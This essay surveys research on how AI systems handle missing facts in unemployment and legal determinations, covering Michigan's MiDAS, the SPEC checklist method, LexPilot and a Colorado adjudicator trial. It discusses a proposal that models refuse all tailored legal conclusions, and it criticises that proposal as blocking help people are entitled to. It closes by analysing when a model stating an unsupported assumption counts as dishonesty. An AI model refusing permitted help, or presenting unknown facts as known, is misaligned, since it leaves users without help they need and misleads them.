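Unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. The adjudicator who decides a claim starts from what the worker and the employer wrote on their forms. Workers often don't know which facts matter, and employers may write "misconduct" without describing what the worker did. In Colorado, the outcome of a claim after a dismissal for misconduct depends on how serious the conduct was, whether it was intentional and what the employer's policies were.

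Michigan's unemployment agency automated this kind of judgment badly. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used a program called MiDAS to find and punish fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS was not advanced artificial intelligence and only followed fixed "logic trees". When an employer's wage records didn't match a worker's claim, MiDAS sent the worker a questionnaire. It had no way to assess intent, but if the worker didn't reply within 10 days (14 for those who used paper mail), it recorded that the worker had deliberately lied. Some multiple-choice answers had the same effect, even if the worker also indicated that any mistake was unintentional.

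Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and she did not answer it. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

The agency also assumed when people had earned their wages. It averaged the pay an employer reported for a quarter over the whole quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have earned wages while claiming. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report on cases that staff had also handled, linked 72% of the reversals to this averaging.

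Afane and colleagues write that the system falsely accused more than 20,000 people. This matches an early count by the Associated Press (2017), which reported that the state had overturned 20,965 of the 22,427 findings it had reviewed. The state eventually reversed about 44,000 findings, although some people had more than one. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer made and 44% of the 22,589 the computer referred to an investigator, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Most of these workers had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

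MiDAS worked through a kind of checklist, and staff who made fraud findings used the same logic trees. But the checklist had no real test of intent, and it treated silence as an admission of fraud. A checklist therefore helps only if it contains the right requirements and has a sound rule for unstated facts.

### The 250 questions

The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment gave Afane and colleagues access to the internal guides it uses to train adjudicators. They used these and the state's statutes to write 250 questions about quitting, dismissal for misconduct, availability for work and other conditions. The facts were complete in 44% of the questions, and the researchers had removed one to four decisive facts from each of the others. In one example, an employer dismissed a worker for using a non-prescribed drug at work, and the statute set five requirements. Standard models reached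 the right result when the description covered all five, but they still reached a verdict when it covered only four.

The researchers gave the same legal materials to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents. On the incomplete cases, GPT 5.2 deferred 30% of the time, Gemini 3 15%, and the other two 8% each, for an average of 15%. Cases that lacked only one fact were the hardest to recognize as incomplete. Sonnet and NotebookLM deferred on 7% of those. GPT 5.2 deferred on 70% of the cases that lacked four facts.

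Sonnet denied the claim in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases and deferred in only about 11, so it must have approved about 34. A wrong denial leaves an unemployed person without income, and someone wrongly approved can end up in debt when the agency asks for the money back.

The standard prompt contained the instruction to "provide clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph" but no indication that a case might be undecidable. Some of the unsupported verdicts may therefore have occurred because models followed this instruction, not because they failed to notice a missing fact.

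### How SPEC works

SPEC divides the work among several calls to a language model. A planning step writes separate instructions for each call to suit the question. In one of the paper's examples, an employer permanently cut a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour for budget reasons, and the worker quit within a week. The usual local rate for the job was $32 to $38. The later steps have to apply Colorado's guidance, which requires that the cut was unreasonable and that the worker objected to it and did not accept the new terms.

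1. SPEC retrieves every relevant passage from the statutes and guides, in the original wording. It may not draw any conclusions at this stage.
2. The first agent (a model call with a set role) turns the passages into a checklist. It lists required elements, considerations that may or may not apply, and principles from case law. For the pay cut, the required elements are an unreasonable reduction and an objection. The considerations include whether the employer singled out this worker and whether similar workers accepted the cut.
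3. The second agent compares each item with the facts. It marks an item "satisfied" and quotes the supporting words, or marks it "unaddressed". It then judges whether each unaddressed item is critical, which means that the law requires it or that it could decide the outcome. The description of the pay cut doesn't mention an objection, so that item is unaddressed and critical.
4. The third agent reviews both earlier steps. It can overturn a "satisfied" mark if the fact isn't legally sufficient, and it can close a gap if the missing fact follows reasonably from the stated ones. Here it would have to decide whether quitting within a week shows that the worker objected.
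5. If no critical gap remains, SPEC decides the claim. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the information that an adjudicator needs to obtain.

SPEC's rule for silence is the opposite of Michigan's. If nobody mentions a warning, SPEC may not conclude that the employer gave none. If the worker and the employer contradict each other on a point that decides the case, SPEC treats the conflict as a critical gap and leaves it for fact-finding. For example, if the worker writes that she quit because of unpaid wages and the employer writes that she left for a better job, SPEC should not choose the more plausible story.

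Vague statements don't count as facts under these rules. To judge how serious misconduct was, the second agent needs to know how often it happened, its extent and what the worker intended. A comparison such as "longer than" needs numbers, and mentioning a contract does not establish that anyone broke it.

The second agent has no separate mark for a requirement that the facts contradict. This could matter because one contradicted requirement can settle a case even when others are still unknown. SPEC got 90% of the ineligible cases right, so the later steps seem to handle most contradictions correctly. But all of those cases had complete facts, so the result doesn't show what SPEC does when the facts contradict one requirement and leave another unknown.

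### What each part contributes

Afane and colleagues also tried a much simpler remedy, a longer "enhanced" prompt. In it, they told models to check each statutory requirement, not to assume unstated facts, and, if critical information was missing, to answer "inconclusive" and say what it was. To keep the test focused on the main legal issue, they also told models to assume that the worker was available for work and had earned enough to qualify, unless the question indicated otherwise.

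SPEC ran on Sonnet 4.5, so the fairest comparison is with the same model in simpler setups. The table includes the paper's ablations, tests that remove or merge one part of a system to see what it contributes.

| Sonnet 4.5 with | Complete cases | Incomplete cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 84% | 8% | 42% |
| Enhanced prompt | 90% | 44% | 64% |
| SPEC, one agent doing all three jobs | 83% | 75% | 78% |
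| SPEC, listing and matching merged | 85% | 73% | 78% |
| SPEC, matching and review merged | 85% | 70% | 77% |
| SPEC, fixed instructions for every question | 86% | 83% | 84% |
| Full SPEC | 89% | 89% | 89% |

Better instructions raised correct deferral from 8% to 44%. Retrieval and an explicit checklist raised it to 75%, even with a single agent, and separating the three jobs added another 14 points. A developer who can't build the whole system could get most of the benefit from the checklist. Afane and colleagues consider the independent reviewer the most important part, because merging it with the matching step gave the lowest score. But the three merged versions differ by only five points on 139 cases, which is too little to rank them confidently.

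The researchers then gave GPT 5.2 the enhanced prompt together with five established methods for improving a model's reasoning. In chain-of-thought, the model writes out its steps, and in tree-of-thoughts it explores several lines of reasoning. In self-consistency, it makes several attempts, which are compared for agreement. In Reflexion, it criticizes and revises its own answer, and in multi-agent debate, several copies argue with each other. The researchers ran each method again with explicit instructions to look for gaps.

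| GPT 5.2, enhanced prompt plus | Complete | Incomplete | Complete, told to look for gaps | Incomplete, told to look for gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 87% | 57% | 74% | 87% |
| Tree-of-thoughts | 81% | 64% | 53% | 96% |
| Self-consistency | 85% | 58% | 72% | 84% |
| Reflexion | 84% | 56% | 50% | 91% |
| Multi-agent debate | 76% | 49% | 50% | 87% |

With the enhanced prompt alone, GPT 5.2 scored 68% on complete cases and 90% on incomplete ones. All five methods made it decide more often, and correct deferral on incomplete cases fell to between 49% and 64%. The paper does not discuss this drop. The drop resembles the finding in *AbstentionBench* that reasoning training can make models defer less often, and it suggests that extra reasoning helps a model produce a verdict unless something directs that reasoning at missing facts. When the instructions did this, the models found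 most of the incomplete cases, but some versions decided only half of the complete ones correctly.

### When extra caution pays

The enhanced prompt raised GPT 5.2's score from 30% to 90% on incomplete cases and lowered it from 85% to 68% on complete ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many cases are incomplete. If *q* is the share of incomplete cases, overall accuracy is:

standard prompt: 0.85(1 − *q*) + 0.30*q* = 0.85 − 0.55*q*

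enhanced prompt: 0.68(1 − *q*) + 0.90*q* = 0.68 + 0.22*q*

The two are equal when 0.17 = 0.77*q*, which gives a *q* of about 0.22, so the enhanced prompt raises overall accuracy only if more than about 22% of cases are incomplete. SPEC scored 89% on both complete and incomplete cases, so its overall accuracy doesn't depend on how many are incomplete.

| Share of cases that are incomplete | GPT 5.2, standard prompt | GPT 5.2, enhanced prompt | Sonnet 4.5, enhanced prompt | SPEC |
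|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 70% | 85% | 89% |
| 22% | 73% | 73% | 80% | 89% |
| 56% (the test) | 54% | 80% | 64% | 89% |
| 87% | 37% | 87% | 50% | 89% |

The last row uses a figure that Afane and colleagues cite from the Colorado agency's trial of AI fact-finding. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjudicators in the trial asked for more information in 87% of claims. Afane and colleagues conclude that SPEC's advantage would probably be even greater in real use. That is true compared with the standard prompt, and with Sonnet under the enhanced prompt, but SPEC's lead over GPT 5.2 with the enhanced prompt shrinks from nine points to two. Each SPEC score is uncertain by about five or six points in either direction because there are so few test cases, so a two-point lead means very little.

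The 87% also doesn't describe unemployment claims in general, because it comes from 200 claims in which the worker had quit. The researchers chose these claims partly by whether the original adjudicator had asked follow-up questions. A layoff that the employer doesn't dispute may need no further facts.

Overall accuracy also treats an unsupported decision and a needless deferral as equally bad. Suppose an unsupported decision is five times as bad, and every complete case that the enhanced prompt lost was a needless deferral. The break-even share then falls from 22% to about 5%. Michigan's experience is a reason to use this kind of weighting when a decision can lead to penalties and seized tax refunds. For an ordinary claim, the two errors may be closer in severity, because a needless deferral can delay money that someone needs for rent.

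### How far the result can be trusted

There is strong evidence that a checklist helped Sonnet 4.5 on these questions. Full SPEC beat the enhanced prompt by 45 points on incomplete cases and lost only one point on complete cases. It is less certain how well the result applies to other models and to real claims.

Afane and colleagues acknowledge that real gaps are messier than deleted facts. Deleting facts tests SPEC's rule for silence well but probably tests its rule for conflicts very little. The scoring was also lenient, because a system got credit for answering "inconclusive" even if it didn't identify which fact the researchers had removed. In practice, a system that misidentified the missing fact would give an adjudicator the wrong questions, and the adjudicator would still have to find the right ones.

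The same team wrote the questions and designed the method, and the paper doesn't mention keeping any questions back for a final test. Afane and colleagues have published the 250 questions and the code, but not Colorado's guides, which are internal documents. Outsiders can therefore run the system with other legal materials, but they can't reproduce the original experiment exactly. No independent team appears to have repeated it.

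SPEC's balance between deciding and deferring also depends on the model. With Gemini 3 it decided too readily, and with GPT 5.2 it was more hesitant to decide complete cases. All of these models are now old, and a newer one might need less help or a different kind of help.

Results from a related test suggest that newer models notice more gaps. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which accidents Minnesota law requires hospitals to report. The researchers split each legal clause into conditions and the facts that establish them, had people check the result, and generated 5,074 cases from it. Of these, 1,362 lacked a decisive fact, which the model could ask for. The models' F1 scores give equal weight to finding the incomplete cases (recall) and avoiding false alarms (precision). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 83 and GPT-5.5 scored 82.

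Those scores can't be compared directly with Colorado's 15%, because the hospital test let models ask questions and give "uncertain" as a verdict. Still, they make it likely that current models would do better than the 2025 systems if their instructions allowed them to defer. It isn't known whether a checklist would still add as much, but anyone with the Colorado questions and a comparable guide could test this.

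### Showing the requirements and enforcing them

A model can write a perfect checklist and then ignore it. In SPEC, the final decision comes only after a review, but the reviewer is also a language model and can approve work that has a gap. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) replaces that last judgment with an ordinary program. Before any checking starts, the system sets which combinations of checks justify each conclusion. An AI agent then examines the record, and the program stores each result and reports a conclusion only if the stored results justify it.

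The test used 480 tasks built from public records, such as deciding whether a report of a software flaw was ready for investigation. An agent that could see the requirements still reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7% of the tasks. With the program in control, it reported none. But refusal alone made the agent less useful, because it often stopped before reaching conclusions it could have justified. It scored 30.1 out of a possible 59.2 points for supported conclusions. Telling it which checks were still worth making raised the score to 45.5, and having the program run the remaining checks raised it to the full 59.2.

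The design also accounts for alternative requirements, unlike a simple checklist. Afane and colleagues' formula treats every unmet requirement as a gap, even though the law often requires only one of several alternatives. For example, a worker who quit may qualify because of a pay cut or a relative's illness. *PRIME* stores these alternatives as separate routes and needs only one of them to be complete. SPEC relies on the agents to treat the second reason as unnecessary once the first is established.

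Khosravi and Huo prove that their program never reports a conclusion that the recorded checks don't authorize. The proof does not cover errors in the rules or in the checks. Software can easily establish whether an advisory has a web address, but deciding whether a worker "objected" to a pay cut requires someone to read a paragraph and make a judgment, and the program will not detect a wrong judgment.

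Other checklist systems handle unknown facts less carefully. *LegalGraphRAG* (2026) uses a checklist prompt that asks whether the facts "strictly satisfy" an element of a law and allows only "true" or "false" as an answer. If the facts don't mention an element, a model that follows this prompt has to mark it false or assume it is true. Marking it false may suit a criminal charge, where doubt favors the accused, but either answer could mislead an employer who forgot to mention something.

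### Where the list comes from

Colorado's adjudicators have a guide that sets out what they must establish for each kind of claim. Most people who ask a chatbot about a dismissal don't have such a guide, so the model must find the requirements itself. If it misses one, its conclusion can be unsupported even when every later step is correct.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) show in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* how hard it is to compile such a list. They asked AI tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state has a given unemployment rule, and compared the answers with a survey that takes U.S. Labor Department attorneys more than six months to compile. STARA, a specialized research tool, was right 83% of the time. Two commercial products, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI, were right 64% and 58% of the time. Always answering "yes" would have scored 50%.

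Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions that existed, and a checklist with that many omissions would let a model conclude too soon. Westlaw AI found 91% but also reported many that did not exist, which would make a model ask for unnecessary facts. The attorneys had missed provisions too. STARA found five states whose programs or laws to help unemployed people start a business were missing from the official survey, and STARA's accuracy rose to 92% after corrections of this kind. A list written by experts is therefore a better starting point, but it also needs checking.

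Even one organization's internal rules can be scattered over many documents. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, built a checker for corporate loans at the Austrian bank Erste Bank, using Claude Opus 4.8. It extracts rules from a 90-paragraph policy and compares each rule with a loan application, but it leaves out 38 related documents and references that the policy cites. Its verdicts include "missing information" and "manual review required" as well as "compliant" and "non-compliant".

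Voboril ran the extraction five times. Of the 37 different rules it produced, 33 appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. That is reassuring, since *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements* (2026) reports that structures that models build from regulations can lack elements or change from run to run. But a stable list can still leave out the same requirement every time. The Erste Bank system discards a requirement if it can't find the corresponding information in the sample applications it consults. This keeps irrelevant rules off the list, but it could also remove a requirement that staff regularly forget to address, and a checker should catch such omissions.

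On 11 real applications, the system found 11 of 13 known exceptions to the policy and some problems that earlier manual reviews had missed. One of its two misses involved an assumed fact. The application listed some protective conditions from an earlier loan, and the system could not determine whether they covered the new one, but it did not flag them as missing. It marked 25 of its 396 checks as "missing information", mostly because a rule referred to a document that the system could not open, so the information may well have existed elsewhere in the bank. The system also tended to flag too much, and nobody counted how often, so its results can't be compared with SPEC's.

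*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, 2026) converts privacy regulations into checklists and decision trees, then has the model ask about each item under both the actual facts and hypothetical ones. This resembles the step in the manual check where the reader changes one fact to see whether the result changes. Kim reports assessments that are more accurate and better supported by the evidence.

### Standards such as "reasonable"

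A checklist works best when the law requires something definite, such as three late arrivals or a deadline of 180 days. It is less clear how a checklist should handle a word like "reasonable", because no single fact satisfies it. SPEC lists the considerations from the guide and treats each one as a question about the facts. For the pay cut, the considerations are whether the employer cut everyone's pay, how the economy and the company were doing, and whether similar workers accepted the change.

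The list is useful even if it can't produce the answer. The 29% cut took the worker's pay well below the usual local range, which suggests it was unreasonable. The case is stronger if the employer singled out this worker, and weaker if everyone took the same cut to keep the company open. A model given neither fact should not state a confident conclusion, and it can use the list to identify which facts to request.

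It is hard to know when a model should stop checking. SPEC's rules treat a factor that the statute requires as a gap if the description doesn't mention it, although the agents may set aside considerations from the guide that don't apply. If a model applied the rule about gaps strictly to every open standard, it would almost never decide, because no description covers every circumstance. A better rule is to defer only if a plausible answer to the open question could change the result. For example, if the employer had cut the pay from $35 to $12 for this worker alone without giving a reason, the state of the local economy would probably make no difference.

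Sometimes all the facts are known and the case is still unclear. Han and colleagues wrote 257 hospital cases like this, in which the policy doesn't cover the situation or contradicts itself. The right response is to pass the case to a person. GPT-5 scored 13 out of 100 at recognizing these cases, while GPT-5.5 scored 80, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74 and Claude Opus 4.7 57. The same models were better at noticing missing facts, so recognizing an unclear policy is harder, but the jump from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 shows that models can improve at it quickly.

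Colorado's test labeled both missing facts and open standards "inconclusive". They need different responses, because an employer's records can supply a missing fact but cannot settle what "reasonable" means. The Erste Bank system uses "missing information" for missing facts and "manual review required" for cases that need human judgment, including a rule with unclear requirements on capital and cash flow. Afane and colleagues don't report separate scores for definite rules and open standards, so SPEC may score much lower than 89% on questions like the pay cut.

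## Asking the user for the missing facts

When SPEC finds a critical gap in a Colorado claim, it lists the facts that an adjudicator still has to obtain. A chatbot has no adjudicator to pass the list to, so it has to ask the user. That takes three skills: noticing that a question is needed, asking one that brings out the missing fact, and using the reply. A model can have one of these skills without the others. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, measured each of them separately. (They are a different team from the one behind *DLawBench*.)

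### What people leave out

Zhang and colleagues first measured how much people omit. They recruited 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, and showed each one 50 Chinese civil cases. The students read the plaintiff's claims and the facts for two minutes, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were the plaintiff, and asked whether a court would support the claims. Legal experts had marked two key details in each case, one for each point that decided it.

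Students without legal training conveyed 68.1% of the key details, and law students conveyed 86.6% in messages of similar length. At least one key detail was missing from 44% of the lay students' messages and 21% of the law students' messages. The students probably forgot some of these details, since they were describing strangers' disputes. Real clients know their own case better, but they may hide facts that embarrass them.

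The researchers then gave the incomplete messages to three models and sorted the responses into four types:

| Response | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the information is insufficient | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| General advice that covers different versions of the missing fact | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| General advice that ignores the missing fact | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
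| Predicts the verdict | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

The first row alone understates how well the models did, because the conditional answers in the second row also address the missing facts. Even so, about 60% to 68% of the responses ignored them. In one case, a farmer complained that a neighbor had taken 500 bundles of cornstalks. The two had recently signed a document to settle a quarrel over sheep. Kimi K2.5 told the farmer to sue for 4,500 yuan without asking whether that document gave the neighbor the cornstalks.

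### Noticing that a question is needed

The benchmark uses 432 Chinese civil judgments from 36 kinds of dispute. Each judgment has a complete and an incomplete consultation with the same number of turns. A language model wrote the consultations, and legal experts corrected them and checked that the omissions prevented a firm conclusion.

The prompt tells the model to predict the verdict on each claim if the facts are sufficient. Otherwise, the model must name one point it needs to verify, explain why that point matters, and ask one specific question about it. Zhang and colleagues did not let it ask about several points at once because they wanted to avoid aggressive questioning and get clearer replies.

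The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.72 for noticing. This is a Macro-F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for complete and incomplete consultations. The separate error rates are more informative:

| Model | Macro-F1 | Asked although the facts were complete | Gave a verdict although facts were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.72 | 39% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.71 | 39% | 19% |
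| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.70 | 38% | 20% |
| LegalOne-8B (a small legal model) | 0.68 | 41% | 23% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.60 | 52% | 28% |

With this prompt, the models asked needless questions more often than they failed to ask necessary ones. If 44 of every 100 users left out a key detail, as in the study of undergraduates, Opus 5 would question about 37 of them and give the other 7 a premature verdict. It would also question about 22 of the 56 users who had supplied every key detail. Zhang and colleagues regard needless questions as the lesser harm, which is reasonable if the model asks only one or two.

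### Asking the right question

To test the second skill on its own, the researchers told the models that a key fact was missing and that they had to ask about it. Each model had two attempts, and it succeeded if at least one question was relevant to the disputed point and the client could answer it from the facts of the case. Opus 5 again did best, with a success rate of 0.74, which means it asked no useful question in about a quarter of the cases.

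LegalOne-8B detected gaps better than all five large open models in the test but asked worse questions than four of them. The three leading models did worst on disputes over an amount of money, perhaps because the relevant figures were scattered through the client's story.

The wording of a question also matters. When experts questioned a language model playing the client, it gave a sufficient answer to 94% of direct questions about a missing fact and 92% of indirect ones in everyday language. Questions that only mentioned a legal concept rarely brought out anything new. In the packer's case, "Was your enforcement non-discriminatory?" only mentions a legal concept, whereas the employer can look up the answer to "Who else was late three times, and what happened to them?"

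Models are particularly weak at asking for evidence. In *PLAWBENCH*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models 60 consultations in which clients were vague or emotional, or left out unfavorable facts. The models had to write at least 25 questions for each client. GPT-5.2 scored highest, covering 79.6% of what the experts' scoring guides required, while GPT-4o covered 47.9%. When the researchers studied weak answers from six leading models, they found that all six had trouble following up on the evidence in a client's story and asking for the specific kind of evidence a claim needed.

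Qiao, one of the benchmark's invented clients, claims unpaid wages from a company and points to the social insurance contributions it paid for her as evidence that she worked there. But she had given the money to her boyfriend, a shareholder, who passed it on in the company's name. If a model asks her, "Did the company pay your contributions?", she will answer yes, which is true but misleading. The model would learn more by asking where the money came from and what records show it.

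The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The test also makes asking easier than it is in practice, because its scoring rules don't penalize irrelevant questions, and few worried clients would answer 25 questions at once.

### Using the reply

The last part of *LexPilot* tests whether asking a simulated client questions helps a model predict the court's decision. The score is 1 for perfect agreement with the court and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Confusing a successful claim with a dismissed one counts four times as heavily as confusing it with a partly successful one. In the second column of results, the model could choose to ask the client up to three questions. For the third and fourth columns, the researchers constructed conversations that recovered all the missing facts or none.

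| Model | No questions | Model's own questions | All missing facts recovered | Questions that missed the point | Complete consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.557 | 0.386 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.532 | 0.373 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.488 | 0.303 | 0.592 |

Asking helped eight of the ten models tested, but it recovered only about a quarter of the score they had lost because of the missing facts. Even after asking, their scores were on average 23.84% lower than with the complete consultation.

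Better questions would close only part of the remaining gap. Opus 5 scored 0.128 lower than it did on complete consultations when it asked its own questions, and still 0.089 lower when the conversation contained every missing fact. The other two models showed a similar pattern. This suggests that models have trouble using facts that arrive late in a conversation, though the complete consultations may also have been easier to follow or contained other useful details.

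All three models performed worse when they asked irrelevant questions than when they asked none. Needless questions may therefore reduce performance as well as waste the user's time, perhaps because the extra conversation distracts the model.

Those results also assume a client who answers promptly and correctly. When the client gave a wrong or incomplete answer and then corrected it, Opus 5's score fell from 0.518 to 0.450 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.479 to 0.435. These declines wiped out more than three-quarters of the benefit of asking for both models, though Zhang and colleagues describe them as limited. An employer who first writes "we dismissed everyone" and then remembers an exception could easily get advice based on the first version. A model should restate the corrected facts before it concludes, so that the user can see which version it used.

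### The Colorado trial

Magesh and colleagues tested whether AI could help adjudicators of unemployment claims in Colorado, who often have to send follow-up questions to the worker or the employer. They built a tool that suggested topics and drafted questions, which the adjudicator could edit. The claims data had to stay inside the agency's systems, so they used small open models based on Llama 3 8B, which they trained on questions from experienced adjudicators.

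Eight adjudicators wrote questions for 200 past claims. Each adjudicator alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, so the researchers could compare the same person's work under both conditions. Six reviewers from the agency then compared questionnaires for the same claim without knowing how each had been produced.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could easily be chance. Editing the drafts took up the time saved in writing them. Questionnaires grew from an average of 3.8 questions to 4.3, and the reviewers found them no better. In the table, *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

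| Comparison | Reviewers' preference | *p* | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with the tool or without it | No clear difference | 0.37 | 750 |
| Tool alone or the original questionnaire | Tool 54%, original 31% | 0.1 | 90 |
| Adjudicator without the tool or the original questionnaire | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% | 0.001 | 105 |
| Adjudicator with the tool or the tool alone | Adjudicator with the tool | below 0.001 | 202 |

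The tool appeared to beat the agency's original questionnaires, but so did the adjudicators working without it. Magesh and colleagues offer three possible reasons why these adjudicators did better. They may have been more skilled than average. They also had no backlog and could see all the information in one place. And they may have taken more care because they knew they were being studied. An agency that tested the tool only against its old files could have credited AI with an improvement that came from better working conditions.

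The tool may still help some people. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and the reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with its help. Without it, their work had been weaker than their colleagues'. Two people are too few to establish that the tool helps, especially since the researchers grouped the adjudicators after they had used it, based on their opinion of it.

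The trial measured the quality of the questions, not whether the replies led to better decisions on claims. Magesh and colleagues suggest using such a tool earlier, while workers are filling in their application, so it can point out missing information immediately. That is closer to what a chatbot does, and it could save weeks of correspondence.

### Four responses to a missing fact

When a model detects that a fact is missing, it can ask the user for it, give a conditional answer, state an assumption and proceed, or refuse. Neither *LexPilot* nor the Colorado trial tested which of these leads users to better decisions. The packer's case shows when each is useful.

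| Response | Best when | In the attendance case |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The user can find the answer, and it could change the advice | "Who else was late three times, and what happened to each of them?" |
| Give a conditional answer | The user may not know or may not reply, and there are only a few possibilities | "If you dismissed everyone who reached the limit, this is probably lawful. If you kept some of them, it may not be." |
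| State an assumption and proceed | The assumption is probably true and the user can see at once if it is wrong | "I assume you are in a US state other than Montana." |
| Refuse | A mistake would do serious harm, and further facts from the user would not make the answer safe | Not justified by the facts so far |

Asking for the missing facts is the best response to the question about enforcement, because the employer has the attendance records and has not yet dismissed anyone. We can estimate the benefit of asking from the invented numbers used earlier for this case, again counting a wrong answer as a loss of 5 units and an unnecessary review as a loss of 1.

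Without the enforcement record, the employer should get a review, which wastes 0.755 units on average. With the record, there is a 70% chance that the employer can rely on "lawful", at a 5% risk of error. There is a 30% chance that it should instead get a review of "unlawful", which is right 70% of the time:

(0.70 × 5 × 0.05) + (0.30 × 0.70) = 0.385

The question therefore saves 0.37 units, so it is worth asking if answering it is less trouble than about a third of an unnecessary legal review. Asking what the factory makes is not worthwhile, because no answer would change the advice.

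A conditional answer is better when the user can't supply the fact. In another of the consultations collected by Zhang and colleagues, a laborer wanted 4,380 yuan in unpaid wages but didn't know whether his legal employer was the boss, Shi, or a foreman called Wang. He had signed an agreement but couldn't remember what it said, so asking him again probably wouldn't have helped much. Gemini 3.1 Pro explained what would follow in each case and recommended suing both men, which was useful advice whichever of them was the employer.

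Conditional answers become unwieldy when several facts are missing. The model can keep the answer short by combining responses, as in this invented reply to the packer's employer:

> I suggest waiting before you dismiss her. I'm assuming you are in a US state other than Montana and have no union contract. If you kept other employees who were late as often, dismissing her could be discriminatory. Who else has reached the limit in the past two years, and what happened to each of them? After that, I'll need to know why she was late and whether she has made any complaints.

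This reply contains one main question, as the prompt in *LexPilot* requires, but the employer also learns what else matters. If the employer stops reading there, it at least knows that it doesn't yet have a positive answer.

### Should a model refuse to give legal conclusions?

Some lawyers want refusal to be compulsory. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* defends its author's earlier proposal that models be hard-coded to refuse to give "tailored legal conclusions", whatever the user instructs. It first argues that a model that tells a user what to do about her own case may be practicing law without a license. In Illinois, where Nippon Life sued OpenAI, practicing law includes giving legal advice and preparing court papers, and only licensed people may do it.

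The second argument for a fixed rule is that a conversation can drift from explanation to advice as the model keeps agreeing with the user, and a fixed rule is less likely than a model's judgment to give way. A fixed rule could also be easier to enforce. Nippon Life wants the court to order OpenAI to stop practicing law in Illinois, and the post argues that OpenAI could obey only by redesigning its system. Somebody would have to specify which outputs the system must refuse and how to measure whether it refuses them.

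A refusal also prevents unsupported conclusions, but it prevents supported ones too. This matters most to people who have no other source of advice, including many who go to court without a lawyer. According to figures that Lou and Shin collect, about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. They also cite an older figure that 98% of tenants facing eviction in New York had no lawyer.

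The post accepts much of this objection. It argues that a model should not refuse as soon as it discusses the user's own situation, because that would block harmless explanations that people without a lawyer need. It proposes two triggers instead:

- A *boundary trigger* applies when the model is about to recommend a course of action or write a document for the user to sign or file. The model then asks for missing facts about jurisdiction, separates what the user claims from what the record shows, presents the counterarguments, calibrates its confidence and slows down.
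- A *heightened-risk trigger* applies when the user mentions a deadline, possible criminal charges, a final judgment against them or an existing lawyer. The model then stops and sends the user to a licensed lawyer.

The boundary trigger suits the packer's employer well, because it would make the model ask where the packer works and check the claim of consistent enforcement against the records. But the post doesn't explain what the model may do once the employer has replied. It defends these steps partly on the ground that none of them gives a conclusion about the user's case. If the model may never give one, the employer will have answered every question and still not know whether the dismissal is lawful.

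The heightened-risk trigger is harder to defend as written. Stopping would have made sense for the woman in the Nippon Life case, who already had a lawyer and a final judgment against her. But most legal disputes, including almost every eviction, involve deadlines, so the trigger would cut off many people just when they need help most. The post includes no test of how often either trigger would apply or what users would do next.

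People without lawyers are also the least able to notice a wrong answer, so removing the trigger would expose them to a different harm. The trigger could instead change what the model does first. Suppose the packer asks for help with a discrimination claim five months after losing her job. The model should begin with the filing deadline, which may be only a month away, and tell her how to file a charge and where to look for free legal help. It can then ask what happened to her coworkers, without predicting whether she will win.

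## Whether an unstated assumption is a failure of honesty

Suppose a model had written the attendance answer. An employer who noticed the sentence "Since you apply the policy to everyone in the same way" might feel lied to, because nobody had told the model this. The sentence is unsupported regardless of how the model came to write it, but whether it is dishonest depends on what the model had registered about the employer's message when it wrote the sentence.

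| Case | What happened | Error or dishonesty? | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed gap | The model did not register that the message leaves out enforcement | Error | It still fails to name enforcement when someone asks which facts are missing |
| Unchecked gap | The model could have named the gap if asked, but did not check | Error, closer to carelessness | It names the gap in a new conversation, but nothing shows that it registered the gap while writing |
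| Known gap | The model represented the gap internally and still wrote as if it knew the fact | Could count as dishonest | A signal of the gap is present while it writes, and changing that signal changes the answer |

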